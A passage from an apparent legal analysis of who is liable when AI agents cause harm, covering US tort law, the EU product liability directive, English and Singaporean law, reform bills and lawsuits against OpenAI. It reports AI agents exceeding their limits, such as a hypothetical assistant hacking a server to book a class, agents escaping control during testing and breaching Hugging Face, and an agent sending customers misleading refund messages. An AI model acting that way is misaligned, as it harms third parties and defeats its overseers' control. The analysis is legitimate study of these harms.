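Even if software counts as a product, Section 1 of the Restatement applies only to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. Ramakrishnan points out that this excludes cases where a thief steals a poorly guarded model and uses it to kill people, or where a developer lends a model to an outside tester without checking who works there. In both cases the developer may still be liable in negligence.

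Products liability also doesn't cover a developer's own use of its models. In one of his examples, a developer uses an unreleased model to promote its chatbots on message boards. The model confirms a reader's delusions about his brother, and the reader attacks the brother. The brother can sue the developer for negligence, but not under products liability, because nobody sold or distributed the model that did the harm.

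This exclusion covers some of the most serious incidents of 2026. OpenAI was testing, not selling, the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Anthropic did sell Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false homicide tip, but the copy that sent it was working for Anthropic. It would be a considerable stretch to argue that a developer who sells a defective model should also answer for the same defect when it uses the model itself, since the harm did not come from anything a customer received.

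Courts have extended the rule before, for example to companies that lease goods instead of selling them, but those companies were still supplying goods commercially. Ramakrishnan warns that dropping the commercial requirement would extend strict liability to people nobody wants it to cover. For example, a hobbyist who downloaded a free model and put it in a small public app would become a distributor of any defects in the model.

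### Suing over the insulin

The rule about sales also protects the delivery company, at least as far as the agent is concerned, because the company used the agent and did not sell it. The company could have adopted every alternative in the table except further training. The patient should have a strong negligence claim against the company, and she can use the $4,800 calculation to support it.

Her product claim over the agent would have to be against the developer, or an integrator if there was one. The developer would argue that it only supplied a component, and that the danger came from the goal the delivery company set and the constraint it left out. Under section 5 of the Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product and this made the product defective. In *Garcia*, the judge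 let the claim against Google proceed on allegations that Google had built the underlying model and taken a substantial part in integrating it into the app.

Goldman fears that this could make any developer liable for whatever others build on its model, which could lead developers to stop licensing models to outsiders. The requirement of substantial participation should prevent the worst of that. A developer that only gave the delivery company standard access to its model did not take part in setting up the agent, so it would not be liable on that ground.

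The patient would then need to show that the model itself was defective. She could argue that it had almost certainly learned that heat spoils insulin, and that a reasonably trained model would have asked about cooling before sending medicines in the cheapest vans. If rival models from the same period usually asked, she would have a reasonable claim under the risk-utility test. If none did, she would probably lose against the developer.

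### Why the lost refunds fall outside

Section 1 covers harm to persons or property. The 4,000 customers lost money that the company owed them, and courts do not treat that loss as damage to property. The customers therefore have no product claim, even though there is an obvious safer design in which the agent tells them that the company pays valid claims for late orders.

The risk-utility calculation would work against the customers in any case. An honest message would have saved them $600,000 but cost the company the same amount in refunds, plus the expense of checking the claims, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits would count against honesty. A court could refuse to count money the company already owed as a cost of the better design, but it would then be relying on the customers' contractual right to the refunds. The calculation is different for an injury, because cooling the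 insulin prevents a loss instead of moving it from one party to another.

The messages are also words, so *Garcia*'s exclusion of ideas and expressions might apply to them. The customers could reply that the defect was in the cost target that shaped the messages, though Goldman seems right that the line between design and expression is hard to draw. A bodily injury would not remove this obstacle. If the agent had told the patient that her warm insulin "should be fine", and she had used it and fallen ill, she would have an injury to sue over but would still have to argue that the defect was in the agent's design rather than in what it said.

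## Rules in the European Union, England and Singapore

In most American states, the patient who received the spoiled insulin would have to say what kind of defect the agent had, but in the European Union she would not. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability directive from 1985, applies a single test to every kind of defect and defines software as a product. England and Singapore have no such rule for software and rely mainly on contract and negligence.

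Member states must implement the directive in national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service from that day. The original text started a day later, and the old directive covers only products released before December 9, so neither would have covered products released on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap. Agents released before December 9, 2026 stay under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software.

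### One test of safety

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The same test applies to a cracked bottle and a badly trained model, so a court can apply it without deciding whether a model's weights are its design. The test does not depend on what the buyer expected, so it would not matter that the patient never bought or used the agent.

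Article 7(2) requires courts to consider all the circumstances, including several relevant to AI agents, such as foreseeable use, the effect of other products likely to be connected to the product, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that an agent that later learned harmful behavior was no longer the product it had sold.

The list also includes any failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". For a company that sells a safety filter separately, this comes close to Geistfeld's perfection tax. But such a failure is only one circumstance on the list, so a court could still find that a good filter was not defective.

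Lawyers will probably still argue about alternative designs. Under Article 7(3), a court cannot call a product defective solely because a better one exists, but a rival model that asked about cooling would still be good evidence of what people are entitled to expect. The patient, however, does not have to present an alternative design.

### Help with proof

The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under Article 9, once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could matter a good deal if the evidence is several million lines of agent logs. The disclosure rule is a bigger change for Germany, where parties traditionally have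 few rights to an opponent's documents, than it would be for the United States, where plaintiffs already have broad ones.

Article 10 adds presumptions that the defendant may rebut. A court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The malfunction presumption resembles the American malfunction inference and helps a claimant little when an agent ran as built.

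Article 10(4) is more promising for the patient. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. This may add little in Ireland, where a civil claimant normally has to show only that her account is more likely than not. German judges usually expect something much closer to certainty, so the presumption could decide a case there. The patient might not qualify, though, because her expert can rerun the agent on the same orders, and if that is easy, it is hard to argue that proof is excessively difficult.

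### Updates and undiscoverable defects

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. Article 11(2) removes that defense for software within the manufacturer's control, including when the defect is the lack of an update needed for safety. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer that can supply updates has control. A developer that hosts its own model would therefore remain responsible for defects that appear long after the sale.

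The directive keeps the development-risk defense. Under Article 11(1)(e), a company is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered, either at release or while the product was in the manufacturer's control. This is narrower than a reasonable-care defense because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, regardless of what the company knew or could afford.

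An AI developer will have trouble using this defense. Published research shows that agents under pressure take harmful shortcuts, and enough test runs would reveal most such tendencies in a particular model. The hard cases will involve very rare failures, where the parties will dispute whether a defect "could be discovered" if finding it would have taken a hundred million runs. Article 18 also lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the defense, or exclude it for specific categories of product in the public interest, so a developer might be able to use it in only some countries.

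### The warm insulin under EU law

Article 6 covers personal injury and the resulting financial losses, so the patient could claim the whole $300,000.

In the United States, the delivery company is outside products liability because it used the agent rather than selling it. Article 4(10) of the directive, however, counts as a manufacturer a company that develops a product for its own use, and a product can enter service without being sold. The delivery company licensed the model, but it set the agent's goal, constraints and permissions and deployed it on its own fleet, so a court could reasonably find that it had developed a dispatch agent. The argument would be much weaker if the company had bought a finished agent and only entered a cost target.

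If the company is the manufacturer, the patient should win, because people are entitled to expect a system that dispatches medicines to take account of temperature. The company would also be liable for a defective component it had built in, so she would not have to find out whether the fault lay in the model or the settings.

The patient would probably win under the directive even in the version of the case where her negligence claim fails because the agent met a temperature limit by averaging day and night readings. To avoid liability, the company would have to show that the defect was undiscoverable, but a simulated delivery on a hot day would have revealed it. Under product law, she would get roughly what she would have got under *respondeat superior* if the dispatcher had been human, and no court would have to decide whether software can commit a tort.

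Her claim against the developer is less certain. Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, but under Article 11(1)(f) the developer is not liable if the defect is due to the design of the finished product. The developer would blame the cost target and the missing temperature limit. As in America, her case would depend largely on how rival models behaved. If both companies were liable, she could collect the full sum from either, and neither could reduce it by blaming the other or relying on a contract.

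### What the directive leaves to national law

The 4,000 customers who gave up their refunds have no claim under the directive, because Article 6 does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used only for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. Most victims of the 2026 incidents would have no claim either. Hugging Face is a company, and only natural persons can claim. The database that PocketOS lost held professional data.

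These victims depend on national law, which the directive leaves in place for claims in contract and claims based on something other than a defect, such as fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help them. According to the Future of Life Institute, it would have covered fault-based claims for damage caused by an AI system's output, or by its failure to produce one. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but they would have had easier access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption of causation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

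Each of the EU's 27 member states applies its own law to careless AI developers. French law in principle compensates financial loss caused by fault. German law generally requires injury to a protected right, such as health or property, unless the defendant acted intentionally or broke a law meant to protect the victim. A customer cheated by a badly tested agent might therefore have a claim against its developer in France but not in Germany.

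### Google's own words

On May 28, 2026 the Munich regional court LG München I (2026) held Google directly liable, without any theory of agency, for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. According to TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, some searches that included the word "scam" produced a summary describing a publishing house and its subsidiary as known for dubious business practices. The court ordered Google to stop repeating this and several related claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

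PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court considered the summaries to be Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the rules that protect search engines and hosts. The court reasoned that the summaries were newly worded, that they contained claims found in no source, and that treating them like search results would have left victims without a remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected the argument that readers can check the sources.

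Because the court treated the statement as Google's own, it did not have to decide whether the software resembled an employee or what knowledge to attribute to it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The theory is easiest to apply to an order to stop, which requires no fault in German law. Damages usually require fault, and treating a statement as Google's own does not prove that Google was careless.

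The ruling is also not final, and Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. Days later another regional court, LG Berlin II (2026), ruled on a trademark owner's argument that a search provider was responsible for brand names in AI-written answers because the provider controlled the algorithms and created new content. The law firm SKW Schwarz sees the two courts as taking different approaches, so a company cannot yet be sure how a German court would treat its AI system's output.

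The refund messages are an easier case than the search summaries. The delivery company could hardly claim to be a neutral intermediary, because it sent the messages to its own customers about its own debts. The customers can sue in contract for the refunds. They can also rely on the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers statements that are factually correct but likely to deceive the average consumer, and does not require intent. Consumer organizations can bring such claims for many people at once, which makes a loss of $150 each worth pursuing. The customers should therefore win against the company, but probably not against the developer, which did not communicate with them.

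### England without vicarious liability

English law reaches many of the same results through older rules. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Lavy, Munden and colleagues explain how English law applies to harm that nobody caused deliberately. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published this legal statement on July 7, 2026. The statement does not bind courts, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that judges have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements.

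The statement rejects vicarious liability for an AI system because the system is not a legal person and so cannot commit the wrong that the doctrine requires. An employer is still liable if an employee uses AI carelessly. Under English law, a company may also owe a non-delegable duty, which it cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. In an example reported in *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a hospital trust whose diagnostic tool harms a patient cannot escape liability by blaming the developer.

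According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a party with a non-delegable duty of care is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. Hospital patients, and perhaps people who rely on a pharmacy, could base a claim on this duty instead of vicarious liability. But English courts usually describe it as a duty to ensure that whoever does the work takes care, so a judge may still have to decide what it means for software to take care.

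Most other victims must prove negligence. According to the statement, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Whittaker adds that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. Mandagere reports a comparison between an AI system and a child, whose deliberate act does not usually break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the injury. The comparison is apt because parents in England are not vicariously liable for their children but can be liable for supervising them negligently.

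English courts can also help claimants prove their case when evidence is missing because the defendant breached a duty. For example, if a developer failed to log inputs it should have logged, a court may judge the claimant's evidence generously and the developer's critically.

England now differs most from the EU on products liability. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the old European directive and probably does not cover software sold by itself, though the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this. A patient injured by a robot with faulty software could have a strict liability claim, but a patient injured because software picked the wrong van could not. The second patient would bear the loss herself if the delivery company had taken reasonable care and owed no non-delegable duty. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, acknowledged to the Law Gazette that consultation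 had raised questions about this gap.

The refund customers would do better, because a company that presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf will generally be liable for the chatbot's negligent misstatements. The result in *Moffatt* was similar. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* explains that negligence claims for purely financial loss need a "special relationship" between the parties, so the developer would probably not be liable, as in America.

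### Singapore and the agent that hacked a server

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records the discussions of more than 20 people from law firms, universities, government and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Most thought contract and negligence law could handle many cases, though victims would struggle with cost and proof. They noted that Singapore's product liability rules are narrow and do not cover losses from AI. They briefly considered agency law and set it aside.

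Their main example resembles the Australian gym booking, which became public three months later. Alice tells her assistant to sign her up for a popular class at midnight and to ask before doing anything drastic. The assistant needs a document with her details, but it is on a cloud company's server that is down for maintenance. The assistant writes in its reasoning that it ought to consult her, but she is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks the server. The cloud company loses money, and strangers whose data leaks have their identities stolen.

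The group found problems with nearly every step of a negligence claim. The assistant's supplier had no relationship with the strangers, so a court might hold that it owed them no duty. Each company might have taken every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty. Breaking in to book a class is also so extreme that the resulting loss might be too remote for anyone to recover.

Some members replied that the law requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the way it happens. The leading authority is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. He won because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. On this reasoning, it would not matter that nobody predicted how an agent would spoil a patient's insulin. She would still have to show that someone had been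 careless, which *Hughes* does not help her do.

Others went further and argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so a company that gives an agent more freedom accepts the risk. That argument would make almost any harm foreseeable, and the group recognized that a court would still need to define the type of harm.

The group disagreed about strict liability. Supporters wanted to spare victims a technical dispute between companies, while opponents feared open-ended claims and thought it unfair to treat a developer that tests thoroughly like one that doesn't. Possible compromises were to limit strict liability to high-risk uses, to sales to consumers, or to victims within one or two steps of the agent. Under the last limit, the cloud company might recover damages but the people whose data it stored might not. The group made no recommendation and left open who should pay when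 everyone has been careful.

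## Proposals to widen negligence or impose strict liability

American reformers disagree about who should pay when everyone has been careful, a question the Singapore group left open. Ramakrishnan would mostly leave that loss with the victim but make it easier to sue a careless developer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, and the Future of Life Institute would make developers pay for certain harms however careful they were.

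### A duty not to release agents that cheat people

Negligence law often gives no claim to people who lose money, liberty or peace of mind without a physical injury, a gap that Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black hole". Courts could close parts of this gap by recognizing duties that are not specific to AI. For example, a few courts have hesitantly considered a general duty to take care not to imprison people wrongly.

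Most general duties would cover too much, though. If developers had to take care not to cause anyone severe emotional distress, a company might be liable for retiring a chatbot that its users had grown attached to. A general duty not to enable fraud would expose a programmer to liability for teaching a teenager to code if the teenager later used the skill to steal.

Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a narrower duty, under which developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did it. A developer would be liable only if it was careless, for example by never testing whether its model defrauds people. Courts would use the comparison with a human to identify which harms the developer had to guard against, so nobody would have to treat the agent as an employee.

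He argues partly that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behavior, and the law sometimes holds people to statements that others relied on. Victims rarely relied on these promises, but he thinks governments may have when they held back from regulating. That is a considerable stretch, as he partly concedes. His better argument is that the developer made the agent and its dispositions. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let the victim of an employee's fraud sue the employer, an investment bank, for negligent supervision, even though the victim had lost only money. The court emphasized that the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. The bank had only hired the employee, whereas a developer whose model has deceived people in tests is in a similar position and also built the model.

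Under this duty, the 4,000 refund customers could sue the developer for their $600,000 despite *Ultramares*. They would have to show that the developer was careless and, using the logs, that the messages would have been fraud if a clerk had sent them. Ramakrishnan thinks the case for the duty is strong only where the victim's reliance was reasonable, so the customers might still lose. The agent said that refunds could not be guaranteed, not that the company would refuse them, and the developer could argue that a reasonable customer would have asked anyway. The delivery company may already be liable for its own messages, so the duty would mainly give the customers a second company to sue.

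The patient would gain nothing from it, because ordinary negligence already covers her injury, and carelessly loading the wrong van is neither a crime nor an intentional tort.

Ramakrishnan discusses an agent that repeatedly enters someone's database and damages nothing, but forces the owner to spend heavily on finding out what happened. Tort law generally offers no remedy for this, and the federal hacking law requires intent. He suggests that courts could require developers to take care that their models do not do what the hacking law forbids. A victim could then recover its costs by proving carelessness. Hugging Face might gain a good deal from this duty, but a court would also have to apply it to developers that lose control of a model during testing, because OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage.

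### The behavioral malfunction inference

A plaintiff who has no evidence of carelessness normally loses before a jury considers the case. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself") is an exception. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street, who could not say what the warehouse staff had done wrong. The English court held that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone is careless, so the fall itself was enough evidence to require an answer from the owner.

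Ramakrishnan would create a similar rule for AI models. A plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would reach the jury, which could find the developer careless without expert testimony or any other evidence of carelessness. The jury would not have to do so, and the developer could respond with evidence of thorough testing. The inference would only be evidence of carelessness, whereas in products liability the inference from a malfunction establishes a defect, which can make a careful seller liable.

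One traditional version of *res ipsa* asks whether the thing that caused the injury was under the defendant's exclusive control. That suits a barrel better than a model that thousands of businesses run with their own instructions. A newer version asks whether the accident is of a type that ordinarily results from negligence by the class of people to which the defendant belongs. Ramakrishnan prefers this version but thinks that judges need something more specific. He offers two definitions of a behavioral malfunction, which courts could use separately or together:

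- The model did something that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort.
- The model violated a clear or concrete safety expectation of its user or of a third party.

Neither definition depends on the written specification, so an agent that met its specification can still malfunction under either one. The refund messages would count as a malfunction under the first definition if they amounted to fraud. The insulin delivery would count only under the second, since anyone who orders insulin expects it to arrive fit to use.

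The patient's claim against the developer would then reach the jury, but the jury might reasonably blame the delivery company instead, because warm insulin suggests a careless courier at least as strongly as a badly trained model. She could cite *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a man woke from an appendectomy with an injured shoulder. California's Supreme Court let him use the inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, and left them to explain what had happened. But courts have mostly confined that case to similar facts, and the patient already has a strong negligence claim against the delivery company.

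The strength of the inference also depends on how much more often careless developers' models misbehave. Suppose that half of all developers are careless, and that their models defraud someone in 9 of every 100,000 tasks. If careful developers' models do so in 1 of every 100,000, there is a 90% chance that the developer of a model that commits fraud was careless. If careful developers' models do so in 8 of every 100,000, the chance is only 53%, and the fraud is very weak evidence of carelessness. Nobody has measured these rates. Most of the models in Li and colleagues' benchmark broke rules often, so either carelessness is very common or the usual precautions do not help much.

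Ramakrishnan gives another reason for the rule that does not depend on these odds. Many of the people qualified to testify about a frontier model used to work for a developer, own shares in one or need its permission to study its models, so a plaintiff may struggle to find an expert. This is a good reason to let the plaintiff reach the jury without one, though she may then have to face the developer's experts with none of her own.

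### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Neither change would help the patient if everyone had been careful, as in the version of the example where the agent met a temperature limit by averaging day and night readings. Strict liability might help in that case. Courts already impose it for abnormally dangerous activities (the standard example is blasting with explosives). Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The *Restatement (Second)* treats how common the activity is as one of six factors to weigh, which also include how serious the harm is likely to be.

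Weil argues that courts should treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which carries strict liability, because developers do not know how to make these systems reliably safe. Since no developer could pay for the largest disasters, he would also have courts award punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. These damages would charge the developer for the risk of the catastrophe.

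For example, suppose a kind of failure causes 1,000 small accidents for every disaster, and the disaster would leave $1 trillion of damage unpaid. Adding $1 billion to the award for each small accident would make the developer bear the whole expected cost. But nobody knows the real ratio. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. For the patient's $300,000 injury, the punitive award would be more than 3,000 times the compensation.

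Her injury probably would not qualify anyway. Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous, and few people consider advanced AI dangerous because it might choose the wrong van. She could reply that people do fear agents that sacrifice safety to meet a target. If a court agreed, the developer would pay her $300,000 and possibly much more. The refund customers would get nothing, because the rule covers only physical harm.

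### Benefits, common use and capabilities

Ramakrishnan's central criticism of strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but earn only part of the benefit. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a medicine. Each answer is worth $1 to the public, earns the developer 10 cents and causes 30 cents of harm on average. The public gains a net 70 cents per answer, but a strictly liable developer loses 20 cents and would train its model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

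Ramakrishnan quotes Weil's reply that governments should subsidize AI development that benefits other people. But a general grant would not change the developer's reasoning about dosage questions, because each answer would still cost it 20 cents. To change it, legislators would have to subsidize particular answers to particular kinds of question, which is hard to imagine.

This argument is persuasive for information that a few people will misuse, but much less so for the dispatch agent, because the delivery company keeps the savings and the developer can charge for them.

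The requirement that the activity not be in common usage is a problem for anyone asking a court to adopt the rule. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon. Under the Restatement's commentary, electric wires and gas mains are common even where one company runs them all, because they reach most people's homes. AI models are becoming similar in that respect, which weakens the reply Weil's supporters could make that only a handful of companies train frontier models.

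Courts have also generally refused to apply strict liability to those who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. That distinction would protect a developer that licenses a model to a delivery company, but not one that was running the model itself, as OpenAI was before the Hugging Face intrusion.

A court could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but would then have to decide which ones qualify. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. He sees no sharp line between them, only different amounts of risk, and negligence law already weighs risk against the reasons for taking it. He adds that releasing a model that is good at hacking could be justified if it helps defenders more than attackers.

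### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

A legislature can avoid some of these difficulties by writing the rule itself. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills for states to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would simply declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines such harm as any of the following:

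- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or build up over 12 months across all of a developer's models. Any frontier developer that contributed to the model could have to pay the full amount, and none could shift the cost to its customers by contract. The bill would exempt deployers, though they would remain liable under other laws.

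This bill would not make anyone pay for either harm in the medicines example. One injured patient is far short of 500, and lost refunds are not property damage in the usual sense. But injuries at other companies using the same developer's models would count too. At the example's rate of one injury per 80,000 orders, the total would reach 500 after 40 million orders in a year. The developer would then be strictly liable to all of those patients, but with 499 injuries it would owe them nothing under the bill. An individual patient could not easily find out about the others.

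Measuring the harm avoids some arguments about capabilities, but not all, because the bill covers only models capable of causing a catastrophe. It also covers only developers that have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure that states could change. The bill would not cover a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would help the patient more. It sets no minimum amount of harm and would establish that a frontier model is a product. She would still have to prove a defect, but the bill would require courts to consider whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped what the model was doing. An approval button that nobody has time to use would therefore not necessarily protect the developer from liability. If the model was defective, she could collect her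 $300,000 from the developer, or from the delivery company if its own decisions had helped cause the injury. The refund customers would probably still have no claim, because the bill builds on each state's existing product law.

Rhode Island's 2025 strict liability bill, which would judge a model's conduct as if a human had done it, comes closer to covering both harms. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), it would presume that the model had whatever mental state the tort required unless the developer showed otherwise. The customers would then not have to prove from the logs that the agent was trying to mislead them. However, the bill protects only people who were not using the model, and a customer exchanging messages with the agent might count as a user. The bill was pending in a state senate committee in June 2025.

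### Congress and the White House

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The policy works only if the law makes someone liable. In the same report, Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet leave nobody legally responsible. That warning is too pessimistic about the warm insulin case, but fairly accurate about an intrusion that nobody intended.

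Three proposals in Congress would create new liability, each on a different basis. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley's summary of their Senate bill, describes a federal product claim that individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could bring. The developer would be liable for a defective design, a missing warning or a broken express warranty. A deployer would be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The delivery company probably did neither by setting a cost target, so the patient could sue the developer under the bill but would need ordinary negligence law to sue the company, which could most easily have prevented her injury.

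The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, is much narrower. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This is close to a negligence rule for one type of danger, and nobody in the medicines example would be liable under it.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, goes furthest, because it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The developer would probably have to pay the patient, even in the scenario where nobody was careless. It might also have to pay the refund customers, depending on whether the final text counts lost money as harm. When Trahan released her draft, she and the two senators were asking Congress to go further than the administration wanted.

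### The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI under existing law in San Francisco on September 29, 2026, over the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST's legal theory is not *respondeat superior*, although the quoted statement resembles it.

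Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST accuses OpenAI itself of breaking California's computer-crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it, without permission. LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted autonomously, but removing that defense does not prove that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. LASST alleges in its complaint that agents reached the internet by May 26 and took control of an internal software tool on June 26, and that OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 but resumed testing two days later. These facts suggest that OpenAI had reason to expect trouble, but they do not show that anyone there knew its agents were entering Hugging Face's servers. Some agents recognized that their conduct was out of scope, so LASST's case would be much stronger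 if a court attributed an agent's knowledge to the company.

LASST also has to show that it lost money or property, which California's Unfair Competition Law requires of private plaintiffs. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), as long as the work was not preparation for the lawsuit. LASST wants an injunction and legal fees, not damages, and its founder said it sued because Hugging Face had not. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

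Two broader cases followed in November. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents that include the false homicide tip. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out. By early December no court had reported a decision on the merits of any of the three cases.

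The state relies on other theories that don't depend on what OpenAI knew about Hugging Face. One is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court used it to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. The state would have to persuade a court that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is comparable to promoting the paint.

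Its other theory is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and this theory would apply easily to the refund messages. California could sue the delivery company for misleading its customers and would not have to prove fraud. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted one violation for each of the 4,000 customers, the company could owe the state up to $10 million. The court could also order it to pay the customers their $600,000.

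## How much each rule leads companies to spend on safer behaviour

A $10 million penalty would give the delivery company a strong reason to test its agent before using it, but a much smaller sum might be enough. Economists who study accidents, notably Steven Shavell, have a standard way to estimate how much. They assume that a company chooses the level of care that minimizes what it spends on care plus what it expects to pay in damages. If care at level *x* costs *c*(*x*) and leaves a chance *p*(*x*) of an accident, and the company would have to pay *L* afterwards, it minimizes

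*c*(*x*) + *p*(*x*)*L*.

Suppose the warm insulin and the misleading refund messages have a common cause, so that both harms happen or neither does. Together they cost the victims $900,000. An untested agent has a 20% chance of causing them. Basic testing, including fixing what it finds, costs $40,000 and lowers the chance to 8%. Thorough testing costs $100,000 and lowers it to 3%. The last three columns below add the cost of testing to the expected loss.

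| Testing | Cost | Chance of harm | Both harms count | Only the injury counts | Company has only $250,000 to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 20% | $180,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Basic | $40,000 | 8% | $112,000 | $64,000 | $60,000 |
| Thorough | $100,000 | 3% | $127,000 | $109,000 | $107,500 |

Basic testing is best for society because it has the lowest combined cost of testing and harm, at $112,000. Thorough testing costs $60,000 more but prevents only $45,000 more harm.

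### What the company does under each rule

A company that must pay for both harms faces the same totals as society, so it chooses basic testing. Strict liability for both harms would have this effect, and so would *respondeat superior* if courts extended it to software.

If the company pays only for the injury, it does no testing, because $60,000 is less than $64,000. This is roughly the result under products liability, which doesn't cover the refunds.

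The result is close, though. Basic testing lowers the chance of harm by 12 percentage points, so it pays for itself whenever the company would owe more than $333,333. The company would owe slightly less than that for the patient's injury. It would test if 223 of the 4,000 customers also recovered their $150, or if it expected bad publicity to cost it $34,000 in sales. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of several empirical studies in which the risk of reputational harm from litigation deterred companies more than the money they lost in court did.

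The collective knowledge doctrine, which pools what a company's employees knew, could also make basic testing worthwhile. Customers would need only a 6% chance of proving fraud and recovering the full $600,000. Pooling knowledge might improve their chances by that much, even though most courts won't pool intentions.

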